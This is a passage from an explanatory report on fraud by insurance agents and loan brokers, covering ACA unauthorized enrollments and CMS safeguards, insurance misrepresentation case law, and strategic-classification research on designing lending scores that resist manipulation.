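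Even so, the complaint figures suggest the lock did some good. *Unauthorized ACA enrollment, plan change complaints up fourfold since 2023* (Becker's Payer Issues) gives yearly totals of the complaints that CMS confirmed, and GAO separates them by type.

| Confirmed complaints | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized enrollments | 48,787 | 170,880 | 270,521 |
| Unauthorized plan switches | 17,761 | 87,544 | 29,083 |
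| Total | 66,548 | 258,424 | 299,604 |

Complaints about switches fell by two thirds between 2024 and 2025, even though total complaints rose every year. Complaints about enrollments rose by 58% over the same period. The July 2024 lock applied to existing enrollments but exempted new applicants, so agents who could no longer take over a customer's plan could still start a new application, and some probably did.

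The timing makes this less certain. People may complain long after they were enrolled, especially if they first hear of a policy at tax time, so some of the 2025 complaints will be about enrollments from 2024. The stricter login rule took effect only four months before the lock and may have caused part of the fall in switches.

### One-time passcodes

Agents' representatives were among those asking for a stronger safeguard than three-way calling. Ronnell Nolan, who heads the lobbying group Health Agents for America, called it "a bust" and wanted two-factor authentication, as banks use. Honest agents have reason to want this, because they lose clients and commissions when somebody else takes over their records.

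Several states that run their own marketplaces already send the customer a one-time passcode that the agent needs to proceed. Of the three GAO looked at, New Mexico requires a passcode before an agent can carry out enrollment activities, California accepts either a passcode or a three-way call, and Georgia requires a passcode when a new agent takes over a customer. California doesn't let agents search for people. Its software compares identity data and warns of a possible duplicate enrollment, and finding duplicates was the main reason for having a search tool.

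Officials from two of the three states said that unauthorized enrollments and switches were not a significant problem there. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that passcodes work, because GAO did not choose the states at random and state marketplaces differ from the federal one in other ways, such as generally using their own websites.

A passcode also fails if the agent has entered their own phone number as the customer's. The institution should send the passcode to contact details it already holds from another source, or at least look for numbers that appear on many unrelated applications. Oscar, a health insurer, told brokers this autumn to make sure clients could directly access the phone number and email address on their applications.

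| Control | What it stops | What still gets through | Cost to honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent attests to consent | An agent forgetting to ask | Anyone willing to lie | A few seconds |
| Three-way call | An agent who can't impersonate the customer | Impersonators who know basic personal details | Agent and customer must be free at the same time |
| One-time passcode | An agent who can't get at the customer's phone or email | Agents who entered their own number; customers who were tricked or bribed | People without a phone or email need another route |
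| Record locked to one agent | Other agents switching the plan | New applications; false changes by the locked-in agent | Replacing a bad agent takes longer |
| Notice to the customer | Little at first, but the customer can object sooner | Notices sent to a false address, or ignored | More mail and some needless worry |

Notices cost little to send, and they work better when they include the facts the agent entered. CMS could tell customers the income on their application as well as the name of their plan, and send notice of any address change to both the old and new addresses. The hypothetical lender could text the van customer before paying out the loan: "Your broker reported income of 3,200, debts of 9,000 and a loan of 15,000. Is this right?" A customer who earns 2,900 and didn't know about the false figure could then correct it. This won't help if the customer agreed to the lie.

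### What the new checks cost

CMS has now adopted an approach close to the states'. For 2027 coverage, it requires the private websites to verify each customer's identity and get their authorization before an agent can work on an application. The websites had until October 12, 2026 to comply. InsuranceNewsNet's *CMS tells agents to prepare for ACA open enrollment* reports that CMS blamed unauthorized enrollments and switches on uneven checks across the websites.

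HealthSherpa, one of these websites, explains that a customer authorizes each agent once per plan year. Only one authorization can be active at a time, and a new one replaces the old. This is convenient, but because the customer approves the agent rather than the figures, the agent can change the customer's income later in the year without asking again. Requiring a second passcode for changes to income would prevent this, but it would also bother customers whose hours or wages really do change.

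The identity checks affected customers almost immediately. In November, *New ACA identity checks delay health insurance enrollment* (Langford, 2026) reported that they were slowing sign-ups. Brokers asked CMS for later deadlines because some applicants couldn't get through the checks, according to *Brokers urge CMS to extend HealthCare.gov open enrollment deadlines* (Bell, 2026). Anyone who wants coverage from January 1 has to enroll by December 15, so a delay of two weeks can mean a month without insurance.

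Suppose 1.5% of 10,000 applications, or 150, are unauthorized. An identity check stops 90% of those, but it also stops 2% of honest applicants because they can't find a document or they give up. If everyone has to take the check, it stops 135 unauthorized applications and 197 honest ones.

Now suppose the institution checks only applications with warning signs, which appear on 90% of the unauthorized ones and 30% of the honest ones. The check then stops about 122 unauthorized applications and turns away 59 honest people. Compared with checking every application, this misses 13 more unauthorized ones but turns away 138 fewer honest people. That seems worthwhile as long as dishonest agents can't easily avoid the warning signs. CMS has taken this approach, and the triggers that HealthSherpa lists include starting to work with a new agent and having a premium of $30 a month or less after the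 subsidy. But a low premium is also a sign of poverty, so the people who face the extra check are often those least able to go without insurance.

Cleaning up old enrollments carries a similar risk. This summer CMS told insurers to contact people whose policies came through a broker, cost them nothing and lacked a Social Security or immigration number. Insurers must report any policy they can't verify within 60 days so that CMS can cancel it. In September, CMS said it would end coverage for more than 760,000 people whose enrollment it called unauthorized (Hughes, 2026, *CMS freezes new ACA broker registrations for 2027, culls ‘unauthorized’ enrollees*). If 2% of them had wanted their policies, about 15,000 people would have lost insurance they had asked for. An institution that cancels this many policies needs a quick way to restore those it cancelled by mistake.

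### Why CMS reinstated 850 suspended brokers

By October 2024, CMS had also suspended about 850 agents and brokers on reasonable suspicion of fraud or abuse connected with unauthorized enrollments and plan switches. In May 2025, it told GAO that it had reinstated them all.

According to GAO, CMS reinstated the 850 agents "to better fulfill the agency's statutory and regulatory procedures". It is unclear from this wording which procedure CMS had failed to follow, or whether its suspicions about the agents were correct. Some of the 850 were probably dishonest and got their access back, while others may have lost clients for no good reason. Following the proper steps from the start would have been better for the dishonest agents' customers and for any agents who lost clients unfairly.

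At the end of July this year, CMS announced that it would begin by sending 100 agents and brokers notices of its intent to terminate their marketplace agreements. Rupe (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge caution in the wake of CMS action* that agents' organizations praised the effort to remove fraud but said that enforcement had to be based on evidence.

In September CMS went much further and stopped registering new brokers, saying this would help prevent fraud among them. An association of agents sued on October 15 to block the freeze (Casolo (2026), *Agent, broker group sues CMS to block ACA registration freeze*). Marketplace's *Lawsuit challenges freeze on new health insurance brokers ahead of open enrollment* (2026) reports that brokers complained of chaos.

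A freeze stops people from registering just to submit a burst of false applications, but it also shuts out honest newcomers and doesn't restrict existing agents. CMS could instead have admitted new agents with a low limit, such as 20 enrollments, and raised it once the customers had confirmed those enrollments directly. A lender could do the same with a new broker's first 20 loans.

### Life insurance and the missing illness

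Marketplace insurers can't refuse people or charge them more because they are ill, so an agent gains nothing by hiding a disease. Life insurers can do both. Suppose a customer mentions chest pains to a life insurance agent, who says the company only cares about heart attacks and ticks "no" under heart trouble. The insurer charges the ordinary premium, the agent collects the commission, and nobody checks the medical records until the customer dies.

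In New York Life v. Fletcher, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1886, a Missouri man applying for life insurance gave an agent answers that would probably have led the insurer to turn him down. The agent secretly wrote false ones, and the man signed the form without reading it. After he died, the court held that the policy was void. The insurer had sent a copy of the answers with the policy, along with a conspicuous warning that it was not bound by anything the agent had heard but not passed on.

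The court had sided with the customer in an earlier case, Union Mutual v. Wilkinson, from its 1871 term. A couple told the agent that they knew too little about the death of the wife's mother to answer a question about it. The agent instead wrote down what an old woman in the room said. The court ruled that the insurer could not avoid paying by relying on an answer its own agent had supplied. The two decisions differed largely because of the printed limit on the agent's authority.

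Modern American policies usually give the insurer two years to challenge a false answer. If the customer dies in those two years, the family may lose the payout. After that, the insurer generally bears the loss, although some states make exceptions for fraud. An agent's lie therefore does the most harm to families who claim early. An insurer that checks answers only after a claim will never look at most of the false ones.

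### Motor insurance and the cheaper address

A motor insurance agent can often see the price change with each answer. Suppose a 19-year-old who lives in a city gets a quote of 1,100 a year. The agent enters the parents' village address instead, and the price falls to 820. Falsely naming the father as the main driver, which British insurers call "fronting", lowers it to 640. The customer may be pleased with the lower price, but the insurer could refuse to pay a claim after an accident.

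In Newsholme Brothers v Road Transport and General Insurance (1929), the owners of a motor bus told the insurer's agent the truth, but he wrote false answers on the form and they signed it. The English Court of Appeal let the insurer refuse the claim. It reasoned that the agent, although he worked for the insurer, was acting for the owners when he filled in their form, and that they had signed it.

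That is harsh on people who told the truth, and Britain has since changed the rules for consumers. Under a 2012 law, anyone with the insurer's express authority to collect the answers on its behalf counts as the insurer's agent. An independent broker usually counts as the customer's agent, so the customer is bound by the broker's false answer and has to try to recover the money from the broker.

The size of the loss then depends on how blameworthy the false answer was. If the answer was careless and the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, the insurer can reduce the payout in proportion. A customer who paid a premium of 640 instead of 1,100 would receive 58% of a 10,000 claim, or about 5,800. If the answer was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can refuse the whole claim. It must still usually compensate anyone the driver injures, and may then try to recover the money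 from the driver.

There is a good argument for making insurers bear the loss whenever a customer told the agent the truth, because insurers choose which agents to deal with and can check their work. But it is hard to prove what the customer said. A customer who knowingly went along with the village address could later blame the agent, and an agent could blame an honest customer.

Insurers can avoid much of this argument by asking the customer directly. Fletcher's insurer sent a copy of the answers, but someone who hadn't read the form was unlikely to read the copy. A short message with the three or four answers that most affect the price, sent to the customer's own phone before the policy starts, is more likely to be read. The insurer can also compare the address with the vehicle's registration, or ask permission to see medical records before it accepts a large life policy. With these checks,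 the agent can still enter the answers, but the insurer doesn't have to rely on the agent alone for the most important ones.

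## Designing scores that are harder to manipulate

An institution that checks the most important answers with the customer must still take an intermediary's word for others. It can design its score on the assumption that some of those answers are false. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects can change their inputs in response to the rule. It helps institutions work out how much people will change their inputs and how the score should allow for this.

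*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces its model with the example of a school that considers how many books an applicant's parents own. The number is a useful predictor at first, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. But books are cheap, and parents who hear about the rule can buy lots of books that nobody reads.

### A lender that expects gaming

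The model is a game with two moves. The institution publishes a decision rule, and the applicant then decides whether to change the inputs, which costs something. The applicant submits

Δ(x) = the x′ that makes f(x′) − c(x, x′) as large as possible.

Here x is the applicant's true inputs and x′ is the inputs on the form. The decision f(x′) is +1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal, c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′, and Δ(x) is the submission with the highest net payoff. An applicant whose true inputs would be approved has no reason to change them. Turning a refusal into an approval gains 2, so an applicant who would be refused changes the inputs only if the cost is less than 2.

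The institution chooses the rule f that maximizes

Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))],

where h(x) is the right decision on the true facts and Pr is the share of applications that get it. An ordinary credit model instead maximizes Pr[h(x) = f(x)], as if everyone would keep submitting the truth.

The hypothetical lender's brokers stand to gain the fee of 300. Suppose each false point on the score costs a broker 10 in effort and risk. Lifting an application with a true score of s to the cut-off then earns the broker a net 300 − 10 × (600 − s), which is zero at a score of 570. If brokers go ahead when they break even, they will lift an application to 600 if it is at most 30 points short and leave the rest alone. The van loan scored 588, so lifting it would cost the broker 120 and bring in the fee of 300.

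The number of false points a broker can profitably add to a score is the fee divided by the cost of each point. At ING's rate, a broker earns 3,575 upfront on a mortgage of 500,000, enough to cover 357 false points at 10 each. No score could withstand that much manipulation. Either false points cost far more on a mortgage, which involves more paperwork, or most brokers are more honest than the model assumes, and probably both are true.

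### Raising the cut-off to 630

A lender that wants applicants with true scores of at least 600, and knows brokers can add 30 points, could raise its cut-off to 630. Brokers would then raise a true 600 to 630, but raising a 599 that far would cost them more than their fee. If every broker did this, the lender would approve exactly the people it wanted, although a reported score of 630 would correspond to a true score of 600.

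Things go badly if only some brokers lie. The smooth line the lender drew through nine months of scores implies that 1,170 applications had true scores from 570 to 599 and 1,260 had true scores from 600 to 629.

| Share of applications from brokers who lie | Unqualified applicants approved at 600 | Qualified applicants refused at 630 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,197 |
| 50% | 585 | 630 |
| 100% | 1,170 | 0 |

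When lying brokers submit 5% of applications, the higher cut-off prevents 59 bad approvals but causes nearly 1,200 wrong refusals, all of them among honest brokers' clients. The other 63 qualified applicants in that range get their loans because their brokers lied. Each honest broker loses about 12 or 13 approvals, worth nearly 3,800 in fees, which creates a strong new reason to start lying. If bad approvals and wrong refusals matter equally, raising the cut-off makes sense only when lying brokers submit more than about 52% of applications.

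The table treats a true 599 as a bad loan and a true 600 as a good one, although their default risks are almost the same. A mistake this close to the cut-off therefore costs the lender little, but it may do more harm to a customer who needed the van.

A lender with one score can find its best cut-off by trying each one, but the problem gets much harder with many inputs and arbitrary costs of changing them. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is then NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, even finding a rule that no small change would improve can take too long.

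Efficient methods do exist for "separable" costs, which have the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}.

Here c₂ is a value attached to the submitted inputs and c₁ is a value attached to the true ones. A cost of ten per false point fits this form, with both values equal to ten times the score. Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and costs were only roughly estimated. They modelled the spammers' responses rather than observing them.

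### Who pays for a stricter rule

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what a rule demands of people who deserve to pass. They call this the social burden:

B = E[min c(x, x′) | y = 1].

The minimum is the lowest cost at which a person could get an approval, and E averages that cost over the people who would repay (y = 1). The measure counts this cost whether or not anyone incurs it.

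If applicants with a true score of at least 600 count as qualified, a cut-off of 600 places no burden on them. At a cut-off of 630, an applicant with a true score of 610 is 20 points short and faces a cost of 200. The average cost for the 1,260 qualified applicants below 630 is about 153. An honest broker won't spend that on false entries, so the customer has to make up the missing points by actually paying off a card, or try another lender.

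Milli and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of costs, any rule that resists gaming better than the ordinary rule also increases the social burden. They suggest setting the cut-off between the ordinary level and the level that is best for the institution, or raising it gradually as people learn to game the rule. Raising it gradually seems wise for a lender that doesn't know how many of its brokers lie.

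The burden also falls unevenly. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. When Milli and colleagues assumed the same cost per point for everyone, the difference in burden between the two groups grew as the cut-off rose. Because the costs were assumed rather than measured, the direction of this result is more informative than its size.

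People with identical scores may face different costs per point. If a point costs one group κ times as much as another, the difference in burden is (κ − 1) times the burden of the group with the lower cost. For example, if a point costs one group 10 and the other 15, κ is 1.5, and an average burden of 153 for the first group becomes about 230 for the second.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows how such differences lead to wrong decisions. Suppose clients should qualify with a true score of 600, and a false point costs practised brokers 10 and new brokers 20, so they can add 30 and 15 points respectively. A cut-off of 630 works for practised brokers' clients but refuses new brokers' clients with true scores from 600 to 614. Lowering it to 615 fixes that but lets in practised brokers' clients with true scores from 585 to 599. Any cut-off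 in between produces some of both mistakes, and both favor the practised brokers. The lender could give each broker a separate cut-off, but customers with the same finances would then face different standards depending on which broker they used.

Hu and colleagues found that making manipulation cheaper for the disadvantaged group can leave everyone except the institution worse off. Suppose the lender has settled on a cut-off of 615, and then new brokers' costs fall from 20 to 10 a point. Every broker can now add 30 points, so the lender raises its cut-off to 630 and no longer makes mistakes. For a client with a true score of 610, a new broker used to need 5 points, costing 100, and now needs 20, costing 200. A practised broker's cost for the same client rises from 50 to 200.

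### Where brokers don't fit the model

*Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual assumptions that everyone knows what manipulation costs, and that each applicant acts alone and immediately finds the best response. These assumptions don't fit brokers well.

A broker's average cost per file falls as the broker handles more files. Suppose it takes effort worth 400 to discover which debt matters to the score, and another 50 to use that knowledge on each file. Nobody would spend 450 to earn a single fee of 300. But a broker with two files spends 500 to earn 600, and after ten files the average cost is only 90. A lender that estimated costs from people who apply once would wrongly conclude that its score was safe from manipulation.

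*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) quotes a Bloomberg story about a scam artist who gamed a lender that scored people on their phone use. Using 30 SIM cards, he studied its approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day.

The broker's payoff also differs from an applicant's, since the broker doesn't have to repay the loan but risks losing a year's fees from the lender.

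A broker's files also affect each other. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) models a harm to applicants that grows as more of them manipulate. For example, a lender may dismiss a few inflated applications as oddities, but many will make it tighten its process for everyone. Each applicant in the model ignores the harm to others, but a broker with thirty false files can't, because each file makes the other twenty-nine more likely to attract attention. A broker may therefore lie less often than thirty separate applicants would.

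In all these models, the people who change the inputs are also the people being judged. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites research on public benefits for evidence on go-betweens. Niehaus and colleagues found that when the officials running a program can be corrupted, using more indicators of poverty can make the targeting worse, because eligibility becomes harder to verify. In Colombia, where local officials learned the formula for the poverty score, Camacho and Conover estimated that the manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. A lender should therefore be wary of adding fields to its form to make its score more accurate, because each new field is another input that a broker can change and staff have to check.

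### Less weight on easily changed inputs

Instead of moving the cut-off, the lender can change how much each input counts. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision maker who turns a reported figure x into an assessment Y:

Y = βx + β₀, where x = η + mβγ.

The weight β is how much the assessment rises for each extra unit reported, and β₀ is a constant. The honest figure is η. The person's skill or willingness to game is γ, and m reflects how easily anyone can change this kind of figure. The padding, mβγ, grows with the weight because people have more reason to inflate a figure that counts for more.

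Because γ varies between brokers, the lender can't tell an honest 3,200 from a 2,900 padded to 3,200. If all brokers padded by the same amount, the lender could subtract the padding by adjusting the constant.

Frankel and Kartik illustrate their result with three weights. A naive lender uses 1. A lender that keeps retraining its model on new data may settle at 0.7, and the best weight may be 0.6. The table applies these weights to monthly income. It assumes that honest incomes have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 500, that padding has a standard deviation of 468 when the weight is 1, and that people with high and low incomes are equally good at padding.

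| Weight on stated income | Standard deviation of padding | Best weight according to the new data | Typical error in assessed income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 468 | 0.53 | 468 |
| 0.7 | 327 | 0.70 | 274 |
| 0.6 | 281 | 0.76 | 261 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 500 |

Taking stated incomes at face value, a weight of 1, is hardly better than ignoring them. Retraining stops at 0.7 because the data collected at that weight support keeping it. At 0.6 the lender gives each figure slightly too little weight, but the figures are manipulated less and the assessments are more accurate. In this example, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.7 cuts the error by about 40%, while lowering it from 0.7 to 0.6 cuts it by only about 5%.

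Keeping the weight at 0.6 takes discipline. Fitting the new data will give 0.76, and an analyst who doesn't know why the lender chose 0.6 will probably propose raising it. Competition makes 0.6 harder to keep because, as Frankel and Kartik point out, when many banks use the same information, a bank that deliberately underuses it puts itself at a disadvantage. A small lender's weight will hardly affect brokers who prepare the same figures for a dozen lenders, so by staying at 0.6 the lender would lose accuracy without getting more honest data. For that lender, 0.7 is probably the better choice.

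A low weight also disadvantages honest customers. Someone who really earns 1,000 more than average gets credit for only 600. The lender can reduce this disadvantage by giving income full weight once an employer or bank confirms it. Honest brokers would then have a good reason to get the confirmation.

### The Kenya experiment

To set these weights, a lender has to know how hard each input is to change. Björkegren and colleagues measured this in Kenya, where many lenders offer small loans based on how people use their phones. They built an app that recorded over 1,000 features of phone use and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. As far as they know, nobody had tested this kind of rule on real people trying to game it.

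At first, participants received a flat payment so that their normal phone use could be recorded. In later weeks, the app offered random rewards for particular behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the last stage, it offered up to 1,000 shillings if it classified the participant as, for example, a high earner. Some participants saw the formula it used, while others saw only the prize.

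The model assumes that a person who moves a behavior from its natural level x₀ to x pays a cost of

½c(x − x₀)²,

where c measures how hard that behavior is to change. If the rule pays β for each unit, the person keeps going until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which happens after a change of β/c.

A standard method, which assumes that people won't react, produced a rule for income that paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The estimated number of cents needed to change a person's weekly use by one was 0.480 for calls and 0.035 for texts. The model therefore predicts about one extra call a week (0.625 ÷ 0.480 = 1.3) but eleven fewer texts (0.395 ÷ 0.035 = 11.3). The adjusted rule lowered the payment for calls only slightly, to 0.542 cents, but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents, which reduces the predicted drop to three texts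 a week.

The next table shows the typical error in what the rules paid people, averaged over all the characteristics that the app tried to guess.

| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw only the prize | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When participants saw the formula, the adjusted rule's error was 11% smaller than the standard rule's, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.021). When they saw only the prize, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. The result for income alone was also too uncertain to be strong evidence. Revealing the formula increased the standard rule's error by 23%, while revealing it and switching to the adjusted rule increased the error by 9.3%.

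The model overestimated the standard rule's error once people saw the formula, forecasting $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64. The adjusted rule it was used to design still had a lower error, $4.13, which was close to the forecast of $4.02.

The experiment gives good reason to measure how hard inputs are to manipulate, but the 11% improvement may not carry over to broker lending. Brokers can type any number, whereas participants had to make real calls, and brokers earn fees for years rather than a few dollars over several weeks.

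### Estimating costs at a lender

A lender can't easily pay brokers to falsify applications and see what happens, but it has cheaper ways to estimate manipulation costs. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to the study's rewards. The costs estimated from these guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). Even so, the study's online appendix reports that a rule based on the guesses would have reduced the predicted error for income from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 using measured costs. The guesses made no real difference for intelligence. A lender could reasonably start by asking its fraud investigators and a few former brokers which fields are easiest to fake.

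The lender can also estimate how brokers respond from past changes to the score. Suppose it once increased the points for each 1,000 less in debt from 10 to 15, and stated debts then fell by an average of 400 compared with credit bureau records. If brokers respond in proportion, each point of weight leads them to leave out about 80 of debt. At a weight of 20, stated debts would average 1,600 below bureau records. Five years of old applications may be enough to estimate this for several fields. The lender should check that nothing else, such as the brokers' fees, changed at the same time.

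In simulations, Björkegren and colleagues found that dropping every input people can easily change made the rules harder to game but also discarded useful information, and sometimes made the predictions worse.

### Inputs that affect repayment

Some researchers would use only inputs that cause the outcome. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of an exam, which may lead students to study and so learn something useful. Paying off a car loan to get a better score is similar, because it makes the customer a safer borrower.

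But a broker can omit a debt from the form even if it makes default more likely. An unreported car loan still makes the customer less able to pay. So the lender needs to know both whether an input affects repayment and whether a broker can change it without changing the facts.

| Input | Effect on repayment | How someone could distort it | Sensible weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Larger loans mean larger instalments | Hard to distort, since the customer signs for it | Full |
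| Debts typed by the broker | Direct | Leave one out | Low until a credit bureau confirms them |
| Income confirmed by the employer | Direct | Find an employer willing to lie | Full |
| Bank balance on one day | Weak | Borrow money for a week | Low, or use a six-month average |
| Years at an address, typed by the broker | Mostly a sign of stability | Type a larger number | Little or none |

A rule that used only causes of repayment would also lose some good predictors. A long record of paying bills on time doesn't give a borrower the money for the next instalment, but it predicts repayment and is hard for a broker to fake if the bank supplies it.

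### Retraining and changed incentives

Many institutions deal with gaming by retraining their models on recent data. This works fairly well if the amount of padding stays steady, but it can fail badly if people adapt to each new version of the model.

Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule with three inputs, in which the best predictor at first was also the easiest to change. The original rule relied heavily on that input, and people exploited it. Retraining shifted the weight to the other two inputs, so people changed those instead, and the next version went back to the first. The squared error in use went from 4,198 to 1,491 and back to 4,215, and it never settled. Their adjusted rule had an error of about 7, though they chose the example's numbers to show how much harm manipulation can do. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to their method after about four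 rounds and then got worse.

Every version in the first simulation looked accurate on its training data, so a lender should judge a new score by the loans it makes after introducing that score.

A model can also fail when every input is true. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) examines American subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006, when lenders were selling more and more of their loans to investors. The investors saw hard information, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. They couldn't see what a loan officer might learn in an interview, so a lender that planned to sell the loan had little reason to collect that information. Those two hard measures explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

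Suppose loan officers turn away applicants whose jobs look insecure, and 5% of the borrowers they approve at a certain credit score default. If the officers stop asking about jobs, the default rate at that score might rise to 8%. A model trained on the earlier loans would still predict 5%, because none of its inputs have changed.

Rajan and colleagues found that a model trained on loans from 1997 to 2000 predicted too few defaults among later loans, and the error grew as lenders sold more of them. It was worst for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits, for whom a loan officer's judgment mattered most. When they tested a model on loans from 1999 and 2000, before sales had grown so much, the average error was close to zero. Updating the model regularly and accounting for house prices removed only about half of the error on later loans.

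Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) describe an incentive for lenders to make loans that look good on the facts reported to investors, even when unreported facts suggest a worse borrower. A broker who knows how the score works can do the same without entering anything false, by bringing in customers who score well but have problems that don't appear on the form.

But changed incentives can't explain every failure. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested default models on mortgages made from 2004 to 2016 and found that the models also predicted poorly for loans made after 2008, when the kind of loan sales that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. They blame changes in how well what is known when a loan is made predicts later events, such as a fall in house prices. Training on both good and bad years made a traditional statistical model more stable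 but did little for a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

An unexpected rise in defaults is therefore weak evidence against brokers. The lender can learn more by confirming incomes directly for a random tenth of its loans and comparing those with the rest. Suppose its score predicts a default rate of 2.5% for both groups, but the actual rates are 3.0% for the loans with confirmed incomes and 4.0% for the others. Something that affects all borrowers, such as a weaker economy, probably explains why both groups exceeded the prediction by at least half a percentage point. The most likely explanation for the extra percentage point among the other loans is false incomes. With 10,000 loans a year, the lender would need about two years of data to be reasonably sure that this difference wasn't due to chance.

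The lender can also use the confirmed incomes for retraining, but it shouldn't train a score only on confirmed incomes and then apply it to the incomes brokers report. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, show that some standard methods give biased predictions when the training data are clean and later applicants manipulate their inputs. The lender has both the broker's figure and the confirmed one for each loan it checks, so it can estimate how much brokers overstate income and correct for that in the score.

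## Deciding what to reveal and how many attempts to allow

A lender can publish its scoring rule, hide it, or reveal part of it, for example by naming the main reason for a refusal. If the lender publishes the rule, everyone can see which entries matter. Hiding it keeps someone who applies once from learning this, but a broker who submits files every week sees which ones pass and gradually works the rule out. Partial feedback speeds this up, especially if it is precise.

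### Ten answers find a threshold

Suppose the decision on the van loan depends on the customer's debts, and the form accepts 1,024 different amounts, from 0 to 25,575 in steps of 25. The broker wants to know the highest amount that passes. Entering 12,800 rules out half the possibilities, whatever the answer. Each further answer halves what remains, so after ten answers only one amount is left, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A form that accepted twice as many amounts would take one more answer.

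An exact score reveals far more than a yes or no. If a score multiplies eight inputs by fixed weights and adds the results to a constant, a broker can calculate the whole formula from nine well-chosen submissions. The hypothetical lender shows brokers scores such as 588 and 604, and it should stop doing so before trying subtler measures.

Even with a limit of two attempts per application, a broker with 100 clients would get 200 answers a year, enough for 20 searches of ten answers each. Ten such brokers who shared their results would get 2,000. Real searches would be messier than this example because clients differ, but brokers also learn from every honest submission.

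The lender therefore needs a limit for each broker as well as for each application. It makes more sense to count unsupported changes, in which a broker alters a past fact after a refusal and offers no evidence, than to cap all submissions, which would penalize the busiest brokers. An allowance of ten unsupported changes a year would still permit one complete search. After that, the lender could require a document with every change, without blocking the broker. The count should carry over when a broker changes logins or firms.

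### How hiding the rule can backfire

Secrecy makes brokers harder to predict. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study an institution that designs its rule for applicants who know it, and then hides it. They define the price of opacity as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where f is the real rule and f̂ is the applicants' estimate of it. The first term is the share of wrong decisions when applicants respond to their estimate, and the second is the share when they respond to the real rule.

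A small error in guessing a hidden cut-off can lead to many wrongful refusals. Suppose the lender in the previous section hides its cut-off of 630, which allows for 30 false points, and brokers believe it is 625. They raise their clients' scores to 625, and the lender refuses them all. Only about 215 applicants have true scores from 625 to 629, the range the brokers are wrong about, but the lender wrongly refuses all 1,260 qualified applicants with true scores from 600 to 629. If brokers guessed 635 instead, they would give up on clients with true scores below 605, and the lender would wrongly refuse only about 205 applicants.

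Ghalme and colleagues proved that hiding the rule increases errors whenever it changes the decision for a share of applicants greater than twice err(f, f), the rule's error rate when applicants know it. Below that level, hiding the rule can reduce errors, because applicants' wrong guesses about it sometimes cancel out its mistakes.

They also simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about nine percentage points when applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, and still raised it by about four points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had little information, roughly half the qualified applicants who would have passed under a public rule failed under the hidden one. "Qualified" here meant having a good risk score from Prosper, which isn't the same as repaying.

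One simulated applicant would have got a loan on her true figures, but she changed them because nearly all of her contacts had been refused, and she lost the loan. Each applicant in the model responds only once, whereas a broker who fails at 625 can try again at 630. Secrecy therefore probably harms people who apply alone the most and clients of experienced brokers the least.

In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) consider an institution that judges applicants one at a time and revises its rule as it learns. Applicants see only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the institution's mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), or ten if γ is 0.9.

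Part of the problem is that applicants keep responding to old rules. With γ at 0.9, a new rule has to be in force for seven rounds before it makes up more than half of what they respond to. Refused applications also become less informative. Applicants who know that no entry within reach will pass have no reason to lie, but those who are guessing may lie and still fail, which misleads the institution about who it has refused.

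Shao and colleagues assume that a perfect rule exists, that the institution's method involves no randomness, and that the institution learns the right answer for everyone, including people it turned away. A real lender never finds out whether a refused customer would have repaid, so the factor of ten is better treated as a warning than as a prediction.

### Telling brokers part of the truth

Suppose a false entry costs a broker 225 in effort and risk, and earns a fee of 300 if it works. A broker who knows that the score uses living costs will understate them. If the lender says only that the score uses either living costs or savings, and the broker thinks each is equally likely, the expected fee from falsifying one of them is 150, so the lie isn't worth it.

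*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a true but incomplete statement like this can produce more accurate decisions than full disclosure. It can give qualified people enough information to pass without revealing to unqualified people how to imitate them. The model assumes that all applicants start with the same beliefs about the rule and that the institution knows those beliefs.

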